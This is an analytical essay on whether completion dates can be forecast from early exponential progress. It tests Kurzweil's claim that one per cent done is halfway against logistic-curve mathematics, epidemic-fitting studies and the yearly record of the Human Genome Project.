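# Forecasting Completion from Early Exponential Progress: Genomes, Solar Power, Computing and AI

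## The claim that one per cent done is halfway there

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who has published forecasts about technology since the 1980s, is the best-known defender of predicting when a long project will finish by assuming that its progress will keep doubling. If the amount of finished work doubles every year, he argues, a project that is one per cent complete has only about seven years left. He has applied this reasoning to DNA sequencing, solar power and computing. Some measures of AI capability have also doubled steadily, so the same reasoning could be applied to them.

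Kurzweil's usual example is the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990 and was scheduled to take fifteen years to read the full sequence of human DNA. As Kurzweil tells it, researchers had collected one per cent of the genome after about seven years, and critics took this as proof of failure because the whole would take seven hundred years at that rate. Kurzweil drew the opposite conclusion. "If you double from 1% every year over seven years, you get 100%," he said in May 2007 in a Fortune magazine profile, O'Keefe (2007), *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth*. A decade later, in a conversation that appears in Thompson (2017), *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders and AI ethics*, he recalled his reaction at the time as "We're almost done". The business book *Exponential Organizations* attributes a third wording to him: "That means we're halfway done." The figures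 vary a little between tellings (in a lecture, Kurzweil (2006) had 2 per cent finished after ten years), and whether the project's records support the story is a separate question from whether the arithmetic is right.

### The arithmetic

Two numbers go into the forecast. The completion fraction, f, is the share of a stated total that is already done. The doubling time, d, is how long the quantity takes to double. After t years of steady doubling the fraction has grown to f × 2^(t/d), and the project is complete when this equals 1. Solving for t gives

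doublings left = log₂(1/f)

time left = d × log₂(1/f)

where log₂(1/f) is the power of 2 that yields 1/f. A completion forecast is a date that someone reaches in this way, by multiplying the doubling time by the number of doublings left.

A project that is one per cent complete must grow 100-fold to finish. That takes about 6.6 doublings, since six doublings multiply a quantity by 64 and seven multiply it by 128. A project at half of one per cent needs 7.6 doublings, and one at ten per cent needs 3.3. The time left is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time, so a project at one per cent has about 6.6 years left if its progress doubles every year and 13.2 if it doubles every two years.

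A straight-line forecast assumes instead that the project will continue at its average pace so far. For a project seven years old, that means another 693 years from one per cent, 1,393 years from half a per cent and 63 years from ten per cent. Halving the completion fraction roughly doubles the straight-line forecast, but adds only one doubling time to the exponential forecast. A project at ten per cent has done ten times as much as a project at one per cent, but it still has half as many doublings to go.

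The contrast between seven years and seven hundred is a bit unfair to the critics because it uses the weakest version of their forecast. Their straight line averages over all seven years, including the early ones in which almost nothing happened. In the latest year alone, a yearly doubling would have taken the project from 0.5 to 1 per cent. Had the critics extended a straight line from that year, they would have forecast another 198 years, which is still about thirty times too long if the doubling continues.

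One per cent is halfway only if progress is counted in doublings and the project started at the right point. In another lecture, Kurzweil (2007) said that scientists had collected one ten-thousandth of the genome by 1989. Getting from there to one per cent takes a hundredfold increase, and getting from one per cent to the whole takes another, so one per cent is the midpoint. A project that started at one millionth of its total would reach its midpoint at a tenth of a per cent. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) retells an old story in which an emperor owes the inventor of chess one grain of rice for the first square of the board, two for the second, four for the third, and so on. Halfway across the board, the inventor has about 4 billion grains out of an eventual 18 million trillion, or roughly one four-billionth of the rice.

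So "halfway" refers to time, and nearly all of the work still lies ahead. The last doubling alone accounts for half of the total. The environmental writer Donella Meadows illustrated this with a French riddle about a water lily that doubles in size each day and would cover a pond in 30 days. It covers half the pond on day 29 and, by the same arithmetic, one per cent on about day 23. Meadows used the riddle to warn about problems that grow faster than people can react. In Kurzweil's version, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a lake owner sees lily pads on less than one per cent of the water, goes on holiday, and comes back seven doublings later to a covered lake and dead fish.

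### Why Kurzweil expects the doubling to go on

The genome is one instance of a general argument. Linear growth adds a constant amount in each period, while exponential growth multiplies by a constant factor, so its doubling time stays the same and it has no limit. Over a short stretch the two look alike, so people working in a field project the current pace forward and get dates that are much too late. Kurzweil calls this the "intuitive linear" view. In the 2017 conversation transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, he says it evolved because our ancestors needed to guess where an animal would cross their path, and a straight line was good enough for that. His other standard example is the Internet of the mid-1980s, which had tens of thousands of nodes. Ten yearly doublings multiply that by about a thousand, giving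 tens of millions a decade later.

Kurzweil expects a quantity that has doubled to keep doubling because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which rests on two feedback loops. Engineers use each generation of tools to build the next, and people put more money and effort into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. He accepts that any particular method stops producing gains once its potential is exhausted, but he argues that the pressure to continue then leads to a new method, as when transistors followed vacuum tubes. In the 2007 lecture, he therefore described the long exponential as a series of S-curves laid end to end.

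This is a reasonable answer to the objection that vacuum tubes could only shrink so far, since a new technique can raise the number of calculations per dollar. It is less helpful for a quantity measured as a share of a total, which no technique can raise above 100 per cent. Growth may slow well before that point because the last customers are the hardest to win or the last pieces the hardest to finish.

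Kurzweil also warns against overestimating exponential growth, which takes time. He thinks investors in the Internet bubble of 1997 to 2000 bid share prices far above what even exponential growth could justify, while Internet use grew smoothly through the boom and the bust.

### Growth that levels off

The formula for time left requires the doubling to continue at full speed until the very end. Many quantities slow down first. The level at which such a quantity flattens out is its ceiling, and the standard description of the path towards it is the logistic curve, an S-shape with the equation

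y(t) = K / (1 + 2^(−(t − m)/d))

Here K is the ceiling, m is the moment when the quantity reaches half of it, and d is the doubling time at the start. Long before m, the power of 2 in the denominator is so large that the 1 next to it hardly matters, and y doubles every d years. Long after m, the same term is almost zero and y stays close to K. The curve is steepest at m, the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down.

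When the ceiling is the whole total, K is 100 per cent and y is the completion fraction f. The ratio of the part done to the part not done, f/(1 − f), is the odds. On a logistic curve the odds equal 2^((t − m)/d), so they double every d years throughout, even when f itself has almost stopped rising.

The table shows three forecasts for a project that is seven years old and one per cent complete, with a doubling time of one year.

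| Years from now | Straight line | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100% | Odds on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1% | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1.3% | 4% | 3.9% | 0.04 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 16% | 13.9% | 0.16 |
| 6 | 1.9% | 64% | 39.3% | 0.65 |
| 7 | 2.0% | past 100% | 56.4% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.4% | – | 91.2% | 10 |
| 13 | 2.9% | – | 98.8% | 83 |

After two years the exponential and logistic curves differ by a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little for most measurements to detect. After seven years the exponential project is finished and the logistic one is a little over half done. The logistic project needs about six more years to reach 99 per cent and never reaches 100, so forecasters who use a logistic curve have to specify what level counts as finished. On a logarithmic scale the exponential is a straight line, while the logistic curve starts out straight and then flattens,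 although its odds form a straight line throughout.

The ceiling can also lie below the stated total. With a ceiling of 30 per cent, a logistic curve that starts at 1 per cent goes to 1.9 and then 3.6 per cent over the first two years. The other two curves begin in much the same way, but this one never reaches the total.

### Three claims in one

People who repeat the genome story usually conclude from it that the quantity will keep doubling for a while, that it will reach the whole total, and that reaching the total will bring the promised benefit. These are different claims, and evidence for one can provide almost no support for the next. Kurzweil does not separate them in *Expect exponential progress*, an April 2008 opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor. He writes that solar output doubles every two years, so it could meet all the world's energy demand within two decades, and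 that exponential growth in computing will "unlock a solution to global warming".

The most modest of these claims is that the doubling will continue for a while, and it can be valuable by itself. In the discussion under *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, one reader cites the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, who held that exponential growth must eventually flatten. Another replies that even if something can grow only a hundredfold, knowing that it grows exponentially gives a very different picture of the medium term than believing it is stagnant. Both are right. Five more doublings would turn one per cent into 32 per cent, enough to transform most industries, and growth could then stop permanently.

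Forecasting completion requires a known total and doubling that continues until that total is reached. The genome has a definite number of letters, but the total is much less definite in other cases. In the Fortune profile, O'Keefe reports Kurzweil's belief that humanity is near the "1% moment" in technological growth as a whole, but it is unclear what the total would be. Seven yearly doublings from 2007 would have ended in 2014, yet the dates in the same article are 2027 for computers that surpass human intelligence and about 2045 for the Singularity, Kurzweil's name for a time when technology advances too fast for unaided humans to comprehend. The one per cent here is a figure of speech that nobody had measured, so the formula does not apply to it.

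The benefit depends on how well the proxy, meaning the thing people measure, stands in for the thing they want. Letters of DNA sequence, for example, are a proxy for medical knowledge. Kurzweil has been clear about this, at least in hindsight, writing that completing the genome around 2003 was "just the beginning of another even more daunting process", namely understanding it.

Several kinds of evidence can help test these claims. Mathematics can show how much the early part of a curve reveals about its ceiling, whatever the technology. Histories of particular projects can show whether the doubling lasted to the end and what sustained or stopped it. However, successes are easier to remember than failures, and the *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* complains that his examples look cherry-picked. Examining failed forecasts corrects some of this bias. Statistical studies of many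 technologies correct more of it, especially when they include a backtest, which makes forecasts using only old data and scores them against what happened next. The end of the curve is still unknown for AI, but researchers can track benchmark scores, records of AI use at work, and the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system is predicted to complete with a given probability, usually 50 per cent. These records can show whether a quantity has doubled steadily so far and, with more effort, whether it is a good proxy for useful work.

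## What early data can show about the finish: the mathematics

Suppose a project is one per cent complete and will follow a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent. A forecaster who overlooks the ceiling will predict completion after log₂(100) ≈ 6.64 doublings, but the project will be almost exactly half done on the predicted date.

This is because the logistic project's odds, the completed fraction divided by the remaining fraction, double every d years. At one per cent complete, the odds are 1/99. They reach 1, the halfway point, after log₂(99) = 6.63 doublings, and 99, or 99 per cent complete, after another 6.63. From a starting fraction f, the logistic project takes log₂((1 − f)/f) doublings to reach halfway, while the exponential formula predicts completion after log₂(1/f). These are nearly equal when f is small. On the predicted completion date, the logistic project is 1/(2 −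 f) complete, which is 50.3 per cent if the forecast started from one per cent and 52.6 per cent if it started from ten.

All the waits in this table are in doubling times.

| Complete today | Exponential forecast of completion | Logistic, half done | Logistic, 90% done | Logistic, 99% done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 13.1 | 16.6 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 6.6 | 9.8 | 13.3 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 9.8 |
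| 30% | 1.7 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 7.9 |

Kurzweil's forecast is still fairly good. On the date he predicts completion, the project is half done, so he is wrong by a factor of two, while the critics' straight-line forecast of 2 per cent is wrong by a factor of twenty-five. But one per cent is no longer the halfway point, even in time. If a project began at one ten-thousandth of its total, as the genome did in his telling, then at one per cent it has used only a third of the time it needs to reach 99 per cent.

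The formula's proportional error also grows as the project matures. From 1 per cent complete, reaching 99 per cent takes twice as long as the exponential forecast. From 30 per cent, it takes four and a half times as long, because most of the remaining time lies in the slow stretch near the ceiling.

### Errors in the total and in the doubling time

Even a large error in the estimated total changes the forecast fairly little. If the job is twice as big as the forecaster thought, it needs one more doubling, and if it is 1,000 times as big, it needs about ten more. With a doubling time of one year, the thousandfold error moves the forecast only from 6.6 years to 16.6. Overstating the work already done has the same effect. A forecaster therefore needs only a rough figure for the total, provided that the job has a finite total and that growth can reach it.

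A forecast is more sensitive to errors in the doubling time than to errors in the total. If the forecaster assumes a doubling time of one year and it is really 18 months, getting from one per cent to completion takes ten years instead of 6.6. Underestimating the total tenfold would make the forecast wrong by the same amount.

The doubling time may also change along the way. If each doubling takes g times as long as the one before, n doublings take

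(gⁿ − 1)/(g − 1)

times as long as the first. Here is what that does to the 6.64 doublings from one per cent to the whole.

| Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to completion, in units of the first doubling |
|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 5.0 |
| the same | 6.6 |
| 10% longer | 8.8 |
| 20% longer | 11.8 |
| 50% longer | 27.5 |
| twice as long | 99 |

The last row shows linear growth, in which a quantity grows by a constant amount each year and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Kurzweil and his critics can therefore be seen as disagreeing about the value of g, which he puts at 1 and they put at 2. Most of the interesting possibilities lie in between. Raising g from 1 to just 1.1 adds a third to the waiting time. The statistical studies of past forecasts address how much doubling times drift in practice.

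### Why the first readings hide the ceiling

All of this assumes that growth will carry the project to its total. Whether it will depends on the ceiling, and the early part of a logistic curve contains very little information about that. The curve is the solution of the equation

df/dt = r f (1 − f/K)

where K is the ceiling and r is the initial growth rate, equal to 0.69/d. Without the bracket this is pure exponential growth. The term f/K does all the slowing. When the project is at one per cent and the ceiling is 100 per cent, f/K is 1 per cent, so growth runs at 99 per cent of its initial rate. If the ceiling is 30 per cent, growth runs at 96.7 per cent of its initial rate.

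Someone who knew r exactly might detect that difference, but r has to be estimated from the same few readings. With a ceiling of 100 per cent, three yearly readings ending at one per cent would be 0.252, 0.503 and 1.000 per cent, so the quantity grows by a factor of 1.995 in the first year and 1.990 in the second. With a ceiling of 30 per cent, the factors are 1.983 and 1.967. The only sign of the ceiling is the fall from one factor to the next, which is about 0.25 per cent in the first case and 0.8 per cent in the second. If each reading has a random error of 2 per cent of its own value, the error in comparing the two factors is about 5 per cent, several times larger than either fall.

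Data with errors of only two per cent would be unusually good. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* uses a logistic curve that other researchers had fitted to the regrowth of hard coral in Australian waters. The curve has a ceiling at 79.7 per cent of the sea floor, and the typical error is 2.3 percentage points, which is more than twice the quantity being measured when coral covers one per cent of the floor. According to the paper, readings taken far below the ceiling may contain no information about it. Social statistics can be worse. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) updated a curve of AIDS victims in the United States after ten years and found that the old figures had changed by up to 80 per cent.

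Early data can still rule out low ceilings. On a logistic curve, growth has slowed by the fraction f/K, so if a forecaster can show that it has slowed by less than 10 per cent, the ceiling K must be more than ten times the current level f. For a project at one per cent, that rules out ceilings below about 10 per cent but not those between 10 and 100 per cent, which is the range that matters for a completion forecast. To rule out every ceiling short of 100 per cent at this stage, the forecaster would have to know the change in the growth rate to within about one per cent.

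### Armstrong's objection: the curve may not be logistic

In principle, taking more readings reduces the effect of noise, because errors average out if they are independent. For this reason, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, was dissatisfied with noise as the usual explanation. He points out in *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* that a logistic curve has only three unknowns (its growth rate, its ceiling and its position in time), so three perfect readings would determine it completely. His own explanation is that nobody knows the curve is logistic in the first place, since the logistic is one of many sigmoids, or S-shaped curves.

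These curves differ in how the slowing sets in. In the logistic equation, the slowing increases in direct proportion to the level already reached. This would be right for an epidemic if everybody had the same number of friends, picked at random from the whole population, because once half the population was infected, half of a carrier's friends would be too. But people share friends, and they change their behaviour when they hear about an outbreak. Armstrong plotted several curves with different slowing terms but the same starting level and slope, and they ended up far apart. In one of them, the slowing was absent at first and then switched on suddenly.

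Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues formalised this in *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021). One of their example curves grows exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling, then starts to slow. Even infinitely many perfect readings from the first half would not be enough to determine the ceiling. A project heading for 30 per cent and one heading for 100 would have identical records until both passed 15 per cent.

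The midpoint result depends on growth being logistic. If a project at one per cent instead follows the curve in this example to a ceiling of 100 per cent, it will be 80 per cent done on the completion date given by the exponential forecast, and it will reach 99 per cent after 9.0 doubling times, compared with 13.3 on the logistic curve. A forecaster who expects the project to be half done on that date is therefore assuming logistic growth, which early data cannot confirm.

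Tumour biology offers a plausible example of a late, sudden brake on growth. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* studies a standard model of tumour cells growing in a ball. The ball grows exponentially as long as nutrients reach every cell. With the paper's values, its radius goes from 10 to 120 micrometres before any cells stop dividing, a 1,700-fold increase in volume, or nearly eleven doublings, without slowing. Growth slows once the inner cells begin to starve. Armstrong's own example is the sale of new technology, where the first buyers are enthusiasts. If enthusiasts behave differently from everyone else, early sales can't show whether the majority will ever buy.

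### How much of the curve is enough

Even when the curve really is logistic, a forecaster needs to see a good deal of it. Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured how much by simulation. They generated data from logistic curves, varied the size of the random errors and the share of the curve that the data covered, and fitted a new curve to each set, about 35,000 times in all. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to within 10 per cent, the estimated ceiling will be within 20 per cent of the truth with 90 per cent confidence. (Modis, recalling the study in 2007, put the confidence at 95 per cent.)

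Half the range means data up to the inflection point. The simulated data came from logistic curves, so this is close to a best case, and Armstrong's difficulty does not arise. A project at one per cent of its ceiling has covered a fiftieth of the range the rule requires.

Sandberg and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on earlier data. They took five points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, the last of them at about 27 per cent of the ceiling, added errors of 0.05, and estimated the ceiling by Bayesian methods. Over 500 repetitions the average estimate was 0.88. When they supplied the true growth rate, the average rose to 1.04. They take this as evidence that knowing the underlying process helps. It probably does, but I would not give much weight to how close these averages are to the true ceiling. They had assumed beforehand that the ceiling was equally likely to lie anywhere between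 0 and 2, so the estimate would have been 1.0 even with no data.

Fits to early data also tend to level off too early and too low. Modis, who by 2007 had been fitting two or three S-curves a day for 22 years, warns that every fitting program flattens the curve as early and as low as its constraints allow. He compensates by making several fits with different weights on the data and keeping the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 per cent too low ten years later, though he notes that this was within the error he should have expected. According to Sandberg and colleagues, in fits made before the inflection point, the estimated ceiling tends towards twice the current level and the estimated inflection point towards the present.

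In March 2020, early in the pandemic, *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting* forecast a final total of 972 cases for Afghanistan, 1,897 for Algeria and 28,081 for Albania, a far smaller country than either. Sandberg and colleagues describe its ceilings as large underestimates. They also discuss its suggestion that predictions become reliable once the count passes a third of the ceiling, a rule forecasters can apply only if they already know the ceiling from another source.

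Early data can neither rule out a plateau nor show when one will occur. Steady doubling up to one per cent is therefore no evidence that a project will reach 100 per cent. Anyone who fits an S-curve to early data, however, is likely to find that the slowdown is about to start, and would have found the same thing two doublings earlier. This bias is a reason for caution about sigmoid fits to AI data, such as the one in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which predicts a plateau in the near future.

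### Spain in March 2020

One might hope that the problem goes away once growth has visibly begun to slow. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, tested this on the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain. Their model adds confinement to the standard division of a population into susceptible, infected and removed people. Susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it, or break the rules, at a rate p. If each carrier infects R₀ others at the outset, the number infected eventually falls under confinement only if

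R₀ × p/(p + q) < 1

Above that threshold, the epidemic slows for a while and then resumes exponential growth at a lower rate until it runs out of people to infect. The curve bends whether the epidemic is above or below the threshold, so a bend does not prove that the peak is coming.

The researchers fitted the model to the daily number of active cases from 1 to 29 March, which included more than two weeks of confinement. The fit was good, but only 26 per cent of the parameter values compatible with the data led to a peak caused by confinement. The other 74 per cent led to slower growth. The curve flattened at one end of the 95 per cent interval, while cases kept growing exponentially at the other.

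Cases peaked around 18 April. The forecast assumed the measures already in force, but the government closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, so the peak does not refute the 26 per cent. Such interventions also make it harder to forecast any trend that people are trying to change. Even after the peak, with data up to 9 May, the model's estimate of when active cases would fall below 1,000 was uncertain by about three months.

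Better records would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues generated complete, error-free data from their own model, using values for which confinement fails, and fitted the model to the growing phase alone. The fit still produced a wide range of possible paths and, according to the preprint, *Predictability* (2020), gave confinement a 3 per cent chance of succeeding. Adding more data did not always narrow the range. Three perfect readings fix a logistic curve if they are treated as exact, but this fitting method allowed for errors, as any method for real data must. Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem, in *Limits of Predicting Epidemic Outbreaks*, simulated a logistic epidemic 10,000 times with errors whose variance was one millionth, and found that even then a close fit up to the present did not guarantee an accurate forecast.

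Epidemiologists can forecast an outbreak's final size much better soon after the inflection point, though the forecast is less useful by then. In the second wave of SARS in Toronto in 2003, growth began to slow on 24 May. Using data up to the following day, *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* estimated a final total of 223 cases, with a range of 200 to 247. With data up to 6 June, the estimate was 249, just outside that range. But the turning point could not be detected until a week after it happened.

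### Knowledge from outside the curve

The solution is to estimate the ceiling from something other than the trend. For Zika in Brazil, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* uses the yearly scarcity of mosquitoes from May onward to infer that the epidemic had probably passed its turning point before May 2016. Fixing the turning point this way makes the estimated final size stabilize much sooner. When the ceiling is known, Armstrong suggests drawing the pure exponential up to it and then making an informed guess about how far the real curve will lag behind. The midpoint result does roughly this for a project measured as a share of a total, using the logistic curve to estimate the lag.

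The total is only an upper limit on the ceiling, though. An epidemic, for example, usually stops well before it has infected everyone. In the simplest model, Sandberg and colleagues note, a population reaches herd immunity once a share 1 − 1/R₀ has caught the disease, where R₀ is the number of people each carrier initially infects. That share is half if R₀ is two and two-thirds if it is three. A forecaster who knows R₀ can therefore estimate the ceiling while there are still very few cases, but R₀ is very uncertain in the first weeks of a new disease, when the forecast would be most valuable.

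## The Human Genome Project

In late 1996, six years after the Human Genome Project officially began, *Ramping Up for Production Sequencing*, an article in the project's newsletter, Human Genome News, reported that researchers had sequenced "close to 1%" of the 3 billion letters of human DNA. This gives the best date for Kurzweil's one per cent. Doubling every year from then reaches 100 per cent in mid-2003, and the project's leaders announced completion in April 2003. The founding example is therefore almost exactly right about the date, but less accurate about the yearly doubling and about whether the genome was "complete".

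Kurzweil places the 1 per cent mark later, and his date varies. In his 2007 lecture he put it seven and a half years into the project. Counting from October 1990, that is the spring of 1998, when the project had finished nearly 5 per cent. In his 2006 lecture he allowed ten years for 2 per cent, which would be the autumn of 2000, when the project had finished about a quarter and had a rough version of most of the rest. The seven years given in O'Keefe's profile fit if counted from 1989. The date may vary because a later 1 per cent makes a better story.

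### The yearly record

Progress reports used two measures, finished sequence and draft sequence. The US government's National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI, 2003) defines finished sequence as having fewer than one error per 10,000 letters, with gaps only where current technology cannot reliably resolve the DNA. Draft sequence has more gaps and errors.

Official figures for the late 1990s come from *The Human Genome Project*, testimony to Congress by NHGRI's director (Collins, 1998); *New Goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project*, a five-year plan (Collins, Patrinos, Jordan et al., 1998); and *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project*, an NHGRI press release from early 1999. Those for the next two years come from NHGRI's *International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium Announces "Working Draft" of Human Genome* (2000) and Human Genome News' *Human Genome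 Working Draft* (2001). Press reports fill some of the gaps, including Smaglik's *A Billion Base Pairs Times Two*, Maher's *A Flood in Genomics* and BBC News' *Complete genome map 'in 2003'* (2002).

| Date | Finished | Finished or draft | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–90 | 0.01% | – | Kurzweil |
| 1991–95 | under 1% | – | implied by the 1996 figure |
| Late 1996 | close to 1% | – | Human Genome News |
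| 1997 | 1–5% | – | implied by the figures on either side |
| June 1998 | 5% | 10% | Collins |
| October 1998 | 6% | – | 1998 plan |
| Early 1999 | 9% | 16% | NHGRI |
| Late 1999 | – | about 33% | Smaglik |
| June 2000 | 24% | 85% | NHGRI |
| Early 2001 | over 30% | 90% | Human Genome News |
| November 2001 | 55% | 97% | Maher |
| April 2002 | about 70% | – | BBC News |
| April 2003 | 99% | 99% | NHGRI |

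The percentages for the 1990s are shares of the genome's 3 billion letters, while the 90 per cent for 2001 and the 99 per cent for 2003 are shares of only the part that contains most of the genes.

Progress was steady in some columns of the table but not in others. The total including draft sequence rose from 10 to 16 per cent between June 1998 and early 1999, a doubling time of about 13 months, then jumped to 85 per cent in little more than a year. In June 2000, NHGRI said that the centres had produced over 60 per cent of the sequence in the previous six months.

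Finished sequence grew more smoothly, and faster than Kurzweil says. It went from 1 to 6 per cent of the genome in just under two years, doubling about every nine months. The odds, meaning the ratio of finished to unfinished sequence, rose from 0.010 in late 1996 to 0.064 in October 1998, 0.32 in June 2000 and 1.2 in November 2001. They doubled about every nine months in each of those three intervals, as they would on a logistic curve. The figures are rounded, so the close fit must be partly luck, and the reading for early 2001 may lie a little below the curve.

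Extending the nine-month doubling from late 1996 would have given a completion date of around September 2001. The finished sequence was then about half done, as expected under logistic growth when a forecast ignores the ceiling. Kurzweil's yearly doubling gives a much better date because it is too slow for the early years and ignores the slowdown at the end, and these two errors cancel.

The logistic curve also fails in the last stretch. It predicts that the project would be only 83 per cent finished in April 2003. From the end of 2001, the centres added two or three percentage points a month until they were done, which is closer to the critics' straight line than to either curve. By then they had large factories running near capacity and had agreed to leave out the hardest DNA.

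### Why output rose

The project planned for low output in its early years. Until 1996 it mostly built maps, software and automated equipment, which its method required. A genome map lists landmarks in their order along each chromosome. Researchers copied large fragments of human DNA in bacteria, located each fragment on the map, broke it into pieces short enough for a machine to read, and used a computer to reassemble the pieces by matching their overlaps.

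The goals set in 1993 called for only 80 million letters by 1998 from all species combined, less than 3 per cent of the length of the human genome. According to the 1998 plan, the project had sequenced 180 million human letters and 111 million from other species by that October. The critics in Kurzweil's story therefore thought the project was failing when it was ahead of schedule. A blog post by akkartik (2007) points out that completing one per cent of the map did not mean completing one per cent of the task, because the task included developing the technology. Spending gives some idea of the difference. NHGRI put the worldwide cost of the working draft at about $300 million, a tenth of the $3 billion originally estimated for the whole fifteen-year programme, although that programme also covered much research besides human sequencing.

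Most of the improvements up to 1998 were modest, but they added up. The Sanger Centre, near Cambridge in England, and Washington University in St Louis had together produced half of the world's finished human sequence. Their paper *Toward a Complete Human Genome Sequence* (1998) credits more sensitive dyes, better enzymes, software that took over manual checking, and machines modified to run 96 samples at once instead of 48. Capillary sequencing machines, which draw DNA through very thin tubes instead of slabs of gel, reached the centres in 1999. Collins, Morgan and Patrinos recall in *The Human Genome Project* (2003) that the machines performed poorly for the first few months. But by January 2000 the project was reading 1,000 letters a second, as many as the best-equipped laboratories of the mid-1980s had managed in a day.

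Money also mattered. In early 1999, NHGRI awarded $81.6 million to three American centres, and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, made about $77 million available to the Sanger Centre for the next twelve months. NHGRI also phased out centres that could not reach high output, and five large centres generated 82 per cent of the draft.

By the project's own figures, it could finish 90 million letters a year at about 50 cents each in October 1998, and 1,400 million a year at about 9 cents each in November 2002. Capacity rose nearly sixteenfold. Cheaper sequencing accounts for roughly a factor of 5.6, so annual spending at full capacity must have risen by a factor of about 2.8.

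In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a private venture, soon named Celera Genomics, to sequence the human genome. It planned to use whole-genome shotgun sequencing, which cuts the entire genome into small fragments without mapping them first and uses computers to reassemble them. Collins told Congress in June that nobody had tried the method on such a large genome, that it depended on unproven machines, and that it would probably leave tens of thousands of gaps.

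In February 1999 the public centres agreed to bring their draft forward by 18 months, to the spring of 2000. According to Collins and colleagues, earlier attempts to raise output more than two- or threefold in a year had nearly always failed, and the new schedule required a tenfold increase in a few months. Russo's *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing* reports that Bob Waterston, who ran the Washington University centre, later attributed the acceleration to better machines and Celera's announcement.

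The size of the competition's effect is disputed. In Goodman (1998), *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003*, Collins admits that the private plans had a "crystallizing effect" on the decision to aim for 2003, but he insists that the public project would have gone ahead without them. There is some evidence for his view, since the odds for finished sequence doubled at the same rate before and after Celera's announcement. Competition therefore probably changed the date of the draft much more than the date of the finished genome. Still, the finishing rate might have fallen without the new machines and money, and nobody can say how much of either would have come without a rival.

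### What a forecaster could have known in 1996

Someone who looked into the project when it was one per cent complete could have found good reasons to expect completion by about 2005, though few of them came from extrapolating the curve. In 1995 the Sanger Centre and Washington University had proposed sequencing the whole genome within ten years using existing technology, arguing that larger scale and more automation would lower the cost. When NHGRI announced its pilot projects in 1996, it expected them to produce about 3 per cent of human DNA in two years, and Collins hoped to start on the full sequence "in earnest" in three, which he did. Researchers had also sequenced the yeast genome and were sequencing a worm's by similar methods. The human genome was about thirty times as long as the worm's and more repetitive, but most of it needed the same work on a larger scale.

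The forecaster could not have known about Celera or the rush of 1999. Even insiders were unsure. When leaders of the sequencing effort met in Bermuda in 1996, throughput was too low and costs were too high. In 1998, when 6 per cent of the genome had been sequenced, the project's plan called completion by the end of 2003 an "audacious" goal. At the capacity of that time, sequencing the rest would have taken 31 years.

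That plan can be compared with the exponential forecast, since both could have started from the same data in October 1998. The planners aimed to finish a third of the genome by the end of 2001 and all of it by the end of 2003. Extending the nine-month doubling gives all of it by October 2001. The centres had finished 55 per cent in November 2001 and were done in April 2003. The planners' completion date was therefore eight months too late, and the exponential forecast's was a year and a half too early. The planners knew the budgets, the machines on order and the work that finishing required, and they could also change their efforts if they seemed likely to miss their target.

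### What "complete" left out

The April 2003 sequence omitted about 8 per cent of human DNA. The project had always aimed to sequence the euchromatic part of the genome, which contains most of the genes, and NHGRI said in 2000 that this would leave out about 10 per cent. The omitted DNA consists largely of long, highly repetitive stretches, such as those at the centromeres, the regions near the middle of many chromosomes.

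Goodman reports that in 1998 several of the project's own advisers feared that, without a more exact definition of "complete", leaders could simply declare the sequence complete when 2003 arrived. The standard they adopted was the DNA that laboratories could stably copy and sequence with current technology. The project met that standard. *Finishing the euchromatic sequence of the human genome* (2004) describes a sequence of 2.85 billion letters with 341 gaps, covering about 99 per cent of the euchromatic part of the genome. But a total that depends on current technology is unusual for a completion forecast, because it excludes in advance any DNA that would have halted progress.

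More machines of the same kind could not have finished the rest of the genome, because it was too repetitive to reassemble from short reads. BioWorld's *Telomere to telomere the human genome is done* explains that until fairly recently, sequencers read DNA about a thousand letters at a time. A computer reassembles these reads by matching their overlapping ends. In a centromere, a unit of about 171 letters may recur thousands of times with only small changes, so a thousand-letter read can hold half a dozen near-identical copies and fit equally well in many places. The computer can't tell where the read belongs or how many copies there are. Some of this DNA also failed to survive copying in bacteria, so the project's method never captured it.

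Long-read machines solved both problems. They read single molecules without bacterial copying and produce reads of tens of thousands of letters, sometimes more than a hundred thousand. A read that long can span a whole block of repeats and reach distinctive sequence on either side, or at least include enough of the rare differences between copies to show where it belongs. The Telomere-to-Telomere consortium, named after the caps at the ends of chromosomes, used these reads to assemble a gapless sequence of every chromosome except the Y, which it published in 2022. This sequence added nearly 200 million letters and 1,956 predicted genes, 99 of which probably code for proteins. The consortium finished the Y chromosome in 2023.

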